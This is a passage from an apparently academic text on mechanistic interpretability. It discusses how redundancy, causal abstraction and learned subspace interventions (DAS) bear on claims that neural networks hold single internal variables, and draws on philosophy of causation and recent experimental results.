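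Researchers therefore use greedy searches, which add or remove one component at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one that starts with the whole network and removes unneeded components until every remaining one is needed. If the network has two copies of a variable, such a search removes the copy it tests first and keeps the other. *LAWFUL* (2026) tries eight random orders of removal and keeps the smallest circuit it finds, though a smaller one may exist. A smaller circuit is also the wrong goal when looking for a variable's cell, which must include every copy.

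Learned searches have a similar bias when their training rewards small circuits, and they can also take a lot of compute. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reusable search policy that needs about 2,500 model runs for each new behavior. Finding its smallest circuits requires preparation that adds roughly 40,000 runs per behavior, and an established greedy method still finds smaller ones.

A search that builds up a set has the opposite problem if it scores components by the damage from removing them. Removing either of two copies does nothing, so there is no reason to choose the first one. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combine the effect of removal with the effect of inserting values from the opposite condition. If J is this combined score, G the greedy set and O the best set of the same size, they prove that

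J(G) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) J(O),

provided that adding a component never lowers J. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the gains from single components account for their joint gain.

The OR network shows why combining removal and insertion helps. When only removal is scored, A and B score 0 each and 1 together, so no positive γ exists and the guarantee fails. But inserting a 1 into either copy when X is 0 changes the output. With equal weight on removal and insertion, each copy scores 0.25 and the pair scores 1. This gives γ = 0.5, so the greedy set must reach at least 39% of the best score, and in this case it finds both copies. The guarantee doesn't cover Li and colleagues' search because it used a different, normalized score.

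They applied it to the 384 heads of Pythia-410M. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, all B or C, and they measured how the model's preference between two unrelated answer words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. When the Bs came first, disabling one head removed 90.6% of this shift. When the symbols alternated, disabling three heads removed 91.6%, but when the Cs came first, disabling twelve removed only 65.5%. Disabling random sets of the same size removed 7% or less.

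The heads chosen for one order often failed for another. With eight heads per set, inserting values recovered up to 89% of the shift in some transfers, but in others it left the model further from the target than no intervention did. Different heads may carry the count in different orders, or the model may not have a single variable for the count.

### Aligning one variable with several components

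Testing every set is feasible once earlier work has narrowed the field. *MIB* took four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small that help the model avoid repeating the subject's name in the "Mary and John" sentences. It tested two high-level variables: the subject's name, and whether that name comes first or second. The high-level model predicts the difference between the two names' logits as

0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name,

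where each signal is 1 normally and −1 after an exchange that reverses it. The researchers aligned each variable with every subset of the heads and calculated the mean squared error of the prediction. Some of the results were as follows (lower is better).

| Heads exchanged | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 12.03 | 4.07 |
| 7.9 | 7.90 | 2.80 |
| 8.6 | 5.81 | 4.21 |
| 8.10 | 7.28 | 2.82 |
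| 7.9 and 8.6 | 3.15 | 5.05 |
| 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 | 2.45 | 6.83 |

For position, the best set of heads spans two layers, and no single head comes close to matching it. Adding heads to the set reduces the error, as expected if each head carries a share of the position signal. For the name, adding heads makes the results worse because they also carry the position signal. *MIB* assigns the name to head 8.10, which keeps the heads for name and position in separate sets, although head 7.9 alone does slightly better.

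Aligning the variables with learned subspaces of the heads' outputs reduced the errors further, to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. Both errors are still large. An error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.44 logits, while reversing the name signal should change the output by only 1.54 logits. Comparing the sets is therefore more informative than looking at how well the best one fits.

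*Circuit Condensation* (2026) assigned the output variable to the name mover heads of GPT-2 and exchanged their contributions to the logits, which produced the predicted answer on 99.5% of pairs. In earlier work by Wang and colleagues, replacing three name movers with averages reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Averaging only removes a name, whereas an exchange also supplies a different one, which helps explain the contrast. The 99.5% score doesn't show that the cell includes every component that carries the name, because an answer still counts as correct if the new name outweighs a remaining copy of the old one.

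Yao and colleagues worked with neurons instead of heads. They studied how Pythia models choose the verb in phrases such as "The key to the cabinet is", where the verb must agree with "key". They ranked the MLP neurons of all layers at the subject's position, then changed the top-ranked neurons together. If G is the average log ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs, their two measures are

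necessity = (G_base − G_average)/G_base,

sufficiency = (G_base − G_exchanged)/(G_base − G_source).

G_average is the value after replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, and G_exchanged is the value after setting them to their source activations. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that reached 50% on both. In Pythia-1b, this group had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps and 21 after 18,000, although the model's accuracy had already leveled off. The number then rose to 41 at 50,000 steps.

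A sufficiency score of 50% leaves much unexplained. If G is 3 for the base and −3 for the source, an intervention with 50% sufficiency brings G to 0, where the model has no preference. The rest of the signal may lie in other components. Ranking neurons individually could also miss backup neurons.

In the fully trained model, Yao and colleagues narrowed the main channel for agreement down to 18 neurons and one attention head, out of about 131,000 MLP neurons and 128 heads. Within that head, the information passes through a single dimension. The subject's number is therefore spread over many neurons at one stage and largely concentrated in one dimension at a later stage.

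## The argument from redundancy against a single internal variable

If no single component makes the difference that a concept should make, a sceptic may conclude that the network has no internal variable for that concept. The argument runs as follows:

1. A unique internal variable for a concept would be something whose change alone changes the behavior that depends on the concept.
2. In a redundant network no carrier is like that, and several carriers can produce the behavior.
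3. A redundant network therefore has no unique internal variable for the concept.

If this is sound, it refutes the single-variable claim along with the localist and single-subspace claims.

### Removal finds none, injection finds several

Premise 1 uses the test for causal dependence from the counterfactual theory of causation. Mueller quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who holds that one event causally depends on a second if the first would have happened with the second and would not have happened without it. By this test, when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time, the breaking depends on neither throw.

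Redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but Mueller expects them to be common in networks. All the neurons in a layer act at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. Redundant neurons need not be exact copies. Suppose two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum. Together they raise it only a little further, so removing either one has a small effect, and a search that discards neurons with small effects will discard both.

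Mueller also rejects the idea that researchers can accept missing a few causes. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and searches that test one component at a time would then miss those kinds in particular.

His remedy is to inject activations as well as remove them, but this does not answer the sceptic. In the OR network with two copies, removing either copy alone leaves the output unchanged and injecting either one changes it, so neither test finds exactly one carrier. The problem is worse in a majority-vote network, where three neurons A, B and C all copy the input X and the output is 1 when at least two of them are 1. If an experimenter sets A to 0 when X is 1, or to 1 when X is 0, the output does not change because B and C still match X. The same is true of changing B or C alone, so both tests miss all three neurons, although nothing else in the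 network carries X.

Mueller himself does not draw the sceptic's conclusion. He thinks counterfactual theories are good enough for interpreting networks if researchers read the results correctly. He objects that the usual tests miss causes, which presupposes that those causes exist.

### A variable need not have one place

The word "something" in premise 1 can mean a part of the network or a variable of a simpler causal model. If it means a part, premise 2 is true of the OR network, but it follows only that X has no unique location there. If it means a variable, the relevant change is to every component in the variable's cell, here A and B. Exchanging both together changes the output exactly as the model predicts, so premise 2 is false. The sceptic's argument depends on the word meaning a part in premise 2 and a variable in the conclusion.

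If premise 1 were about parts, it would rule out even the temperature of a gas as a single variable, since changing the motion of any one molecule does not noticeably change the pressure. Physicists still explain pressure by temperature because, as Woodward puts it in *Downward Causation and Levels*, once the temperature is given, further differences among the molecules make almost no difference to the pressure. He calls this conditional independence. Temperature is a single variable even though it is spread over the molecules.

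Premise 1 is also too demanding in some cases without redundancy. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, which depends on the boulder, but his survival does not depend on the boulder, since he would also have lived if it had never moved. A component that detected boulders could therefore control a later component and still fail the test if the experimenter looked only at survival.

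Theories of actual causation are about what caused a particular event, and some accept joint causes. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) sets out a definition by Joseph Halpern. Under this definition, a set of variables is a cause of an outcome if changing all of them would have prevented it, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller set would have been enough. In the OR network with X = 1, the set containing A and B meets this definition. In the backup network, where A = X and B takes over if A is removed, A counts as a cause by itself, because setting A to 0 while holding B at its actual value of 0 changes the output.

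What this definition counts as a cause depends on which alternatives the model includes. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, neither woman alone could have saved Bob by acting differently. He would have survived if Jane had given nothing and Julie had given half a dose, so the pair is the cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, her change alone would have saved him. The pair is then no longer the smallest sufficient set, so Jane is not part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's part in the death should not depend on what Julie might have done.

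The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose one carrier contributes 0.5 and another contributes 1, and the output is True when their sum is at least 1. On other inputs, they contribute 0 and 0.5 respectively. An experimenter who sets one carrier at a time to zero will find that only the larger one changes the output. An experimenter who uses only values from other inputs will have to change both carriers to change the output. Which carriers appear responsible for an output can therefore depend on the kind of intervention.

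A claim about a high-level variable describes how behavior depends on a value across many inputs. It is a general claim like "smoking causes cancer", not a claim about a single case like "smoking caused Bill's cancer". Researchers can establish that the output depends on X without deciding whether A, B or both caused the output in a particular case.

### Merging is cheap

The sceptic can reply that if a defender can justify every proposed variable by pooling components, the single-variable claim has very little content. An alignment may put any set of components into a cell, so the defender can always enlarge the cell until it includes whatever was missing. For example, exchanging an entire hidden layer always produces the source's output, whatever the layer contains.

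Philosophers have raised a similar worry about Woodward's interventionism, which holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the 2003 version of the theory does not effectively constrain which variables may appear in an explanation. As a result, she says, it either gives no basis for preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations that are too abstract.

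A pool can fail these tests, as total cholesterol does, and as a pool of two copies does if a third copy is left out. But a pool of unrelated components can pass them if the components happen to agree on the inputs a researcher has tried, so the defender needs an account of what makes a pool one variable. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, also holds that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing among them.

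### What would make a pool one variable

One requirement is that the components have the same content on all inputs in scope, meaning every input the researcher's claim covers. Two neurons meet this requirement if they agree on all of those inputs because both compute X, but not if they agree only because the test inputs lack variety. A backup is an awkward case because it belongs to the pool only because of the value it takes after another component is removed.

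The effects of the two copies also depend on whether they share *readers*, the later components that use a carrier's value. If every reader combines the two copies, the rest of the network receives one value, but if one reader uses only A and another uses only B, the copies can have separate effects.

Whether the readers are shared becomes visible in a *mixed setting*, a state produced by intervention in which carriers of one variable hold values that disagree. The pool behaves *lawfully* there if each mixed setting amounts to some value of the variable, so that all the readers respond to the setting as they would to that value. For two carriers in states a and b, this means

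R(a, b) = F(g(a, b)).

R is the combined response of all the readers, g assigns a value of the variable to each state, and F gives the response to that value. g must agree with the alignment's map on states that inputs produce. In the OR network, g is the larger of a and b.

Woodward likewise requires that all, or nearly all, low-level states that realize the same value of a high-level cause have the same effect. Otherwise an instruction such as "set the total cholesterol to 200" is ambiguous, because its effect depends on how one carries it out. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a similar constraint, that a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that effect. "Remove the concept" is not yet a well-defined intervention on a redundant network, because it does not specify which carriers to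 change.

A claim about how the network handles its inputs can leave out mixed settings, as the interchange abstraction of Lorenz and Tull does, because no input produces them and training put no pressure on the network's response to them. But ablation and steering routinely create mixed settings, so anyone who wants to use the variable to predict the results of changing some of its carriers needs the function g or a more detailed model.

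#### Changing a variable "alone"

Elsewhere in his work on causation, Woodward uses a condition called independent fixability, which bears on the word "alone" in premise 1. The variables in a causal model satisfy it if one could in principle set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. The condition rules out models that contain both a variable and the parts that make it up. A and B satisfy it because an experimenter can set them to any combination of values, but V and A do not, because V = 0 means that both neurons are 0, which is incompatible with A = 1.

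V therefore cannot change while A and B stay fixed, just as a gas's temperature cannot change while the motion of every molecule stays fixed, so V is not a third cause of the output competing with A and B. "Alone" in premise 1 can only mean that the other high-level variables stay fixed. If it meant that everything else in the network stayed fixed, including the variable's own carriers, no high-level variable could pass.

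Whether A and B are two variables at the higher level depends on whether the network behaves differently under the different combinations of values an experimenter can give them. Being able to set each one independently does not show that they are two variables, because an experimenter can also overwrite the same value separately at two successive stages of a single route.

#### Neither too much nor too little

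Under the philosopher Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality, a cause should be enough for its effect and contain nothing the effect did not need. When the OR network outputs 1, "A is 1" includes something the effect did not need, since B being 1 would also have been enough. "A and B are both 1" includes even more, while "at least one of them is 1" is both needed and enough. Proportionality therefore favors the pool over either copy, and it selects the same rule, g, that makes the mixed settings lawful. It also gives a reason to leave out a neuron that merely correlates with X and has no reader, because the effect would be the same without it.

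However, proportionality alone can lead to the overshooting that Franklin-Hall describes. If an output follows from any of ten unrelated conditions, the proportional cause is "at least one of the ten holds", even though the ten may have nothing in common except this output. Requiring the members of a pool to have the same content on all inputs rules out such pools.

The verdict also depends on which effect we consider. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward says that the proportionality principle is meant to capture how far a causal claim represents the full range of dependencies relevant to a specified effect. If two copies control different outputs and both outputs matter, a single variable leaves out one of those dependencies.

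Woodward suspects that even these conditions are not enough, because a variable could satisfy them and still be too scattered to correspond to anything one could measure or manipulate by ordinary high-level means. He would also like to require a kind of coherence, like that produced by a heat bath acting on all the molecules of a gas together, but admits that he cannot state the requirement precisely. For copies in a network, changing X in the input is an obvious counterpart to the heat bath, because it changes them all. There is no such counterpart for a pool of neurons that only an experimenter with a list of them can change together.

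### Five test cases

The five networks below differ mainly in what their carriers contain and in how later components read them.

Suppose two neurons carry copies of the same concept, and the network combines them with an OR, so either copy is enough. The localist claim fails for each neuron alone but holds for the pair, since the claim allows a set of components. The single-subspace claim holds only if both copies are in the same activation vector. The single-variable claim holds, and it extends to settings where one copy is active and the other is not if the variable counts as on whenever at least one copy is active.

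In a three-way vote, neurons A, B and C all equal X, and the majority determines the output. Exchanging one neuron gives the predicted output only when base and source agree on X, so the IIA is 50%. Exchanging any two, or all three, gives 100%. The localist claim therefore fails for one neuron but holds for any pair. The single-subspace claim requires only that two of the three neurons be in the same activation vector.

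In the vote example, four different cells pass, so there is no unique choice of alignment. This does not show that the network holds several variables, because all three neurons have the same content and the same component reads them. Whenever the neurons' values are mixed, the network responds as if X had the majority's value, so the single-variable claim holds here too.

Let X be 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. Neurons A and B both equal X, but A alone determines the verb and B alone determines the pronoun. If the base subject is "the dogs" and the source subject is "the dog", replacing both neurons' values with their source values changes "are" to "is" and "their" to "its". Replacing only A's value gives "is" with "their".

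The network is then acting on two values of X at once. No rule g can assign this mixed setting to a value of X, because "singular" predicts "is" with "its" and "plural" predicts "are" with "their". A variable with four values would predict the output correctly, but it would just be the pair (A, B).

The single-variable claim, as defined, still holds, because one variable predicts what happens when both carriers change together. But a model with separate variables for the verb's number and the pronoun's is better, because it also predicts what happens when only one carrier changes. The localist claim holds for each output, because A alone controls the verb and B alone controls the pronoun. Premise 2 is therefore false, even though the network stores the same content twice. If A and B are in the same activation vector, exchanging their diagonal changes both outputs correctly, so a perfect score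 for a learned subspace would not show that the two outputs depend on different carriers.

Detectors of different concepts can look like copies of a single variable when the test inputs are too narrow. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make a network more likely to predict the name of a country. Let A be 1 when a text contains geography terms and B be 1 when it contains political terms, and suppose the network predicts a country name when either is 1. If every test text contains both kinds of terms or neither, A and B look exactly like OR copies. Exchanging both then gives an IIA of 100% for the hypothesis that they carry a single variable, "geography".

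Adding a text about rivers and one about elections gives all four combinations of geography and politics. Exchanging both neurons now gives the wrong answer for "geography" whenever the source is the election text, and the IIA falls to 75%. A model with separate variables for geography and politics scores 100% when A or B is exchanged alone. The claim that the pair encodes a single geography variable therefore fails, but the localist and single-subspace claims hold for each topic separately.

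A defender could still combine the two neurons into one variable, "geography or politics", which scores 100% on all four texts. This is a genuine variable as long as every component that reads the two neurons treats them alike, but it is not the concept the researcher started with. If another component predicts "river" only when A is active, even the combined variable fails, because it merges states that have different effects.

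Varying the inputs is the only reliable way to distinguish this case from true copies. If an experimenter sets A and B to different values on the narrow set of texts, the output will be the same as in the OR network. Mueller concludes that researchers need diverse data and several measures of behavior.

Suppose neurons A and B both equal 0.5X, and the output is A + B. Changing either neuron alone changes the output by half, so premise 2 is false as long as the experimenter measures the full range of outputs. For this reason, Mueller does not count additive causes as truly redundant.

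The localist claim fails for one neuron, because changing it produces only half the predicted effect, but the claim holds for the pair. If A and B are in one vector, their diagonal carries X. The direction has to be more exact than for OR copies. With X = 1 as the base and X = 0 as the source, exchanging the coordinate along a line at 30 degrees, rather than the diagonal's 45, gives an output of about 0.07 instead of 0. The single-variable claim holds, and mixed settings also fit this claim if the variable can take intermediate values, since the output with one share missing is the same as for a value of 0.5.

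Contributions that add up are not necessarily shares of one variable. If B were 0.5W, where W is some other property of the input, the output would still be A + B, but the total would be a variable such as "overall evidence" rather than X or W. The adjective and the verb in the film reviews from the previous section are closer to this case.

| Case | Localist claim | Single-subspace claim | Single-variable claim |
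|---|---|---|---|
| OR copies | Fails for one neuron, holds for the pair | Holds if both are in one vector | Holds, also in mixed settings |
| Three-way vote | Fails for one neuron, holds for any two | Holds if two are in one vector | Holds, also in mixed settings |
| Separate readers | Holds for each output; both outputs need the pair | Holds for each output; both need one shared vector | Holds for joint changes, fails in mixed settings |
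| Narrow agreement | Holds for each topic | Holds for each topic | Fails for one topic as an account of the pair |
| Shares | Fails for one neuron, holds for the pair | Holds if both are in one vector | Holds if the variable is graded |

Redundancy alone does not refute the single-variable claim in any of the five cases. Where the claim has problems, it is because the readers are separate or the contents differ.

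### An earlier dispute about distributed storage

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made a related argument about beliefs. They argued that if certain neural networks are the right model of human memory, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist. They took no position on whether the networks are the right model.

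The common-sense view, on their account, is that beliefs are "functionally discrete" states. A person can gain or lose one belief and keep the rest, and a belief can contribute to one inference and not to another. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on either belief or both, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which he used.

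Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills". They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. Every weight helped to store many propositions, so they concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network had used a particular proposition on a given occasion.

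The argument from redundancy starts from one content carried by many components, whereas Ramsey and colleagues started from many contents stored in one set of weights. Both arguments conclude that a content has no separate state because no separate part of the network carries it.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked that step. Inferring that a representation has no causal role because it is not a discrete part assumes that only discrete parts can have causal roles, and Ramsey and colleagues did not argue for this. Egan compared beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease even though the chemical structures that make it up may play no distinct role in biochemistry. This comparison is close to the reply that a variable need not have a single location. It shows that a distributed state can be discrete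 in its effects, but not that any particular network contains such a state.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel say they provide a concrete counterexample, which would be more direct evidence. Egan describes the counterexample as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation. A defender of the original argument could still ask whether the features that behave discretely in such a model are the same ones that are distributed.

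The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a belief caused an action that does not require the belief to be a separate part. As Stich reports it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash calls the emergency services because they believe there has been a crash, and would have called with or without the belief that cats have fur. In Stich's counterexample, Clouseau's belief about the train led to his conclusion, while his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the train belief, Clouseau might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Interpretability researchers later encountered the same problem with backups in attention heads.

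### What joint interventions add

Joint interventions can test which belief led to Clouseau's conclusion in Stich's case if the two beliefs have identifiable carriers. An experimenter would hold the carriers of the hotel belief in their actual, idle state while removing the train belief. If Clouseau no longer reached his conclusion, the train belief must have caused it. If both beliefs had been active and each was sufficient, he would still have reached it. Even then, the beliefs would be two variables with a common effect because their contents differ, and their agreement would be no reason to deny that either exists.

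Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden but functionally discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. Distributed interchange interventions can supply this kind of evidence for values that a network is currently processing. In the two-neuron conjunction network, for example, the encoding of p is functionally discrete, although it can't be seen in any single neuron.

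Ramsey and colleagues also objected that the many networks able to store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that one can describe in terms of units and weights. Causal abstraction allows networks with different weights to fit the same high-level model. The hand-built equality network and the trained ones, for example, all fit a model with a variable for each equality relation. Their outputs change in the same way under matching interventions, though the researcher has to find a separate alignment for each network.

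None of this settles the question about stored beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues denied that a belief is a pattern of activation, because people keep beliefs they are not using, while a pattern lasts only as long as the network processes the relevant input. Interchange interventions change activations but not weights. A test of a stored belief would have to change a set of weights so that the network's answer for "Dogs have fur" reversed and its other 15 answers stayed the same.

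Even a successful change of this kind might prove little. Retraining the network with one answer reversed could produce the change, and the new weights might differ from the old ones everywhere. Calling the whole difference in weights "the belief that dogs have fur" would again merge many components into one variable without justification, unless the same change also had the effects that losing the belief should have on new questions and inferences.

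## Learned interventions that exceed the network's own effect

Most of the evidence for single-subspace claims comes from DAS and similar methods. These methods can find a subspace that the network doesn't use when nobody intervenes, because training selects a subspace for the effect that intervening on it has on the output.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input number x, it computes

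h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third neuron equals the input x and passes it on to the output. The first neuron also equals x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected from the output. The second neuron is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input, but activating it would change the output.

If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Exchanging the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Exchanging the direction halfway between the first two neurons, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives the same output. The source differs from the base by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Exchanging either of the first two neurons alone has no effect on the output, but exchanging v converts part of the change in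 the first into activity in the second.

MLP blocks allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the "Mary and John" task, using DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. They searched the MLP block of layer 8 and the residual stream just after it. The block lies between the heads that send this information and the name movers that use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

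The table shows how much each exchange reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

| What they exchanged | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

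In the residual stream, the "connected" part of a direction is the part that can affect where the name movers attend. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the direction's effect, and exchanging the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random matrices. Removing the disconnected part makes little difference in the residual stream, and they regard the direction there as one that really carries the information.

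### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They regard such effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations and would take well-supported examples as evidence of "latent causal structure".

They first argue that the test for illusions also rejects the third neuron, which is supposed to be the genuine carrier. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the second part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

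This result depends on leaving the second part at its length of 0.45. If the experimenter scales it to a unit vector, as an exchange along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. But v also passes, so the test cannot distinguish the two here. This is because the network's output depends on only one direction, and the connected part of any vector lies along it. The test is more informative for an MLP block, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

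The choice of axes matters too. Suppose we rotate the three-neuron network so that its axes are v, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, −1)/√3. The output does not depend on the value along (1, −1, 2)/√6, and the value along (1, −1, −1)/√3 is 0 on every input. The third neuron is now the suspicious mixture of these two directions, since (1, −1, 2) minus (1, −1, −1) is (0, 0, 3). Wu and colleagues compare the network to the computation x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. On this reading, v and the third neuron each add x, and the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts it.

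Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network. They object that, if the same reading applied to language models, almost every MLP block between two communicating components would contain two carriers that cancel exactly. The geometry guarantees such a pair even if training gave the block no role in the task. A rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would also have to mix the block's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it.

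Finally, Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the signal, so moving the logit difference by almost half is a lot for one component. The objection about low accuracy also doesn't apply to their experiments on facts, where learned directions did change answers, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part or exchanged the whole block.

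### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) compares the effects of learned interventions with the effect of whole-state patching. Because whole-state patching involves no learning, its effect shows what the network itself does with the source's activations at that site. In the name task, both learned directions had larger effects than whole-state patching, including the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

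To see how this is possible, let Δ be the source's activation vector minus the base's. Let w be the gradient of the output, here the log odds of the source's answer against the base's. Each entry of w says how strongly the output responds to a small change in one coordinate. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, exchanging the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Exchanging only a direction d of length 1 changes it by

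e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ),

which is the distance moved along d times the output's response to movement along d. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ. One of them can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together pull the output back.

For many pairs of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz average these quantities in a matrix,

M = E[ ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) ].

The average effect of a direction is then dᵀMd. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the effect of whole-state patching. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the largest effect that any single direction can have. For one pair,

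λ₁ = ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|),

which is greater than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way.

In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The rows of M are (1, ½) and (½, 0), so the trace is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. Exchanging it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), even though the source and the base have the same second coordinate. Exchanging the perpendicular direction adds (0.146, −0.354), which cancels the movement in the second coordinate and lowers the output by 0.207.

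The conjunction network from earlier behaves the same way. On the worked pair, exchanging its whole hidden vector raises O by 1.28, but exchanging only the component along the best single direction, at 32.5 degrees, raises it by 1.35.

If the gradient in the example is (0, 1) instead, it is perpendicular to Δ. Whole-state patching then has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the gradient and Δ has an effect of ½. This direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant part, as Makelov and colleagues describe. But such a combination can't always be detected from the size of its effect. In the three-neuron network, v has exactly the same effect as the whole state, while the best direction has about 2.1 times that effect.

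### Copies that nothing reads

The same matrix arises when the network holds two copies of X but uses only one. Suppose A and B both equal X, and the output is A. When X goes from 0 to 1, Δ is (1, 1) and w is (1, 0), so M again has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0). Exchanging A, the diagonal or the whole state has an effect of 1. Exchanging the direction 22.5 degrees from the A axis, halfway to the diagonal, has an effect of 1.207.

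That exchange sets A to 1.207, which is higher than any input makes it, and B to 0.5. The unread copy increases the difference between the source and the base, and the exchange turns part of that increase into a larger change in A. A researcher looking for the highest score would choose this direction, and might conclude from its weight on B that both neurons help produce the output. If both did, and the output were their average, w and Δ would be parallel and no direction could score above 1.

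The excess grows with the number of neurons that equal X but don't affect the output. If n neurons equal X and the output depends on only one of them, λ₁ is ½(1 + √n), which is 2 for nine neurons and 5.5 for a hundred.

An excess of this size can make one subspace at one position seem to carry X alone when another position also carries it. Suppose the nine neurons, including A, are at one token position, a working copy B is at another, and the output is 1 when A + B exceeds 0.5. With X = 1 as the base and X = 0 as the source, whole-state patching at the first position sets A to 0, but B keeps the output at 1. The best direction at that position lowers A by 2, to −1, which cancels B and changes the output to 0, as the high-level model predicts. The other three base-source pairs also give the right output, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, compared with 75% for whole-state patching.

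### The excess in fourteen language models

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS directions on 90 tasks, covering grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and the choice between names. Their 14 models have between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, a complete cut, where patching the whole state produces exactly T, the full effect of changing the input.

In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction had an effect reliably above T. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded T in 1,096 of them. Across all combinations, its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. The excess persisted on new pairs and in subspaces of up to 64 dimensions.

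This happens because cross-entropy keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so training favors a larger effect even after the exchange has matched what the source input would do. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions from the same starting points with a squared error, which penalizes effects both above and below T. The effects of these directions were a median of 3.0% from T.

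The geometry predicts how large the excess can get. If all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the activations, the best direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3. Most of what changes in the activations at the readout is therefore irrelevant to the answer, just as the unread copies are in the small network.

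Deeper inside the model, the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for 78 tasks in the six smallest models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At one of these, the verb in the film review at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state produces 0.09 of the full effect, while patching the DAS direction produces 0.86. The DAS patch makes the last token attend more to the verb. When the researchers held attention at its base pattern, the effect of DAS dropped to 0.09, the same as that of whole-state patching.

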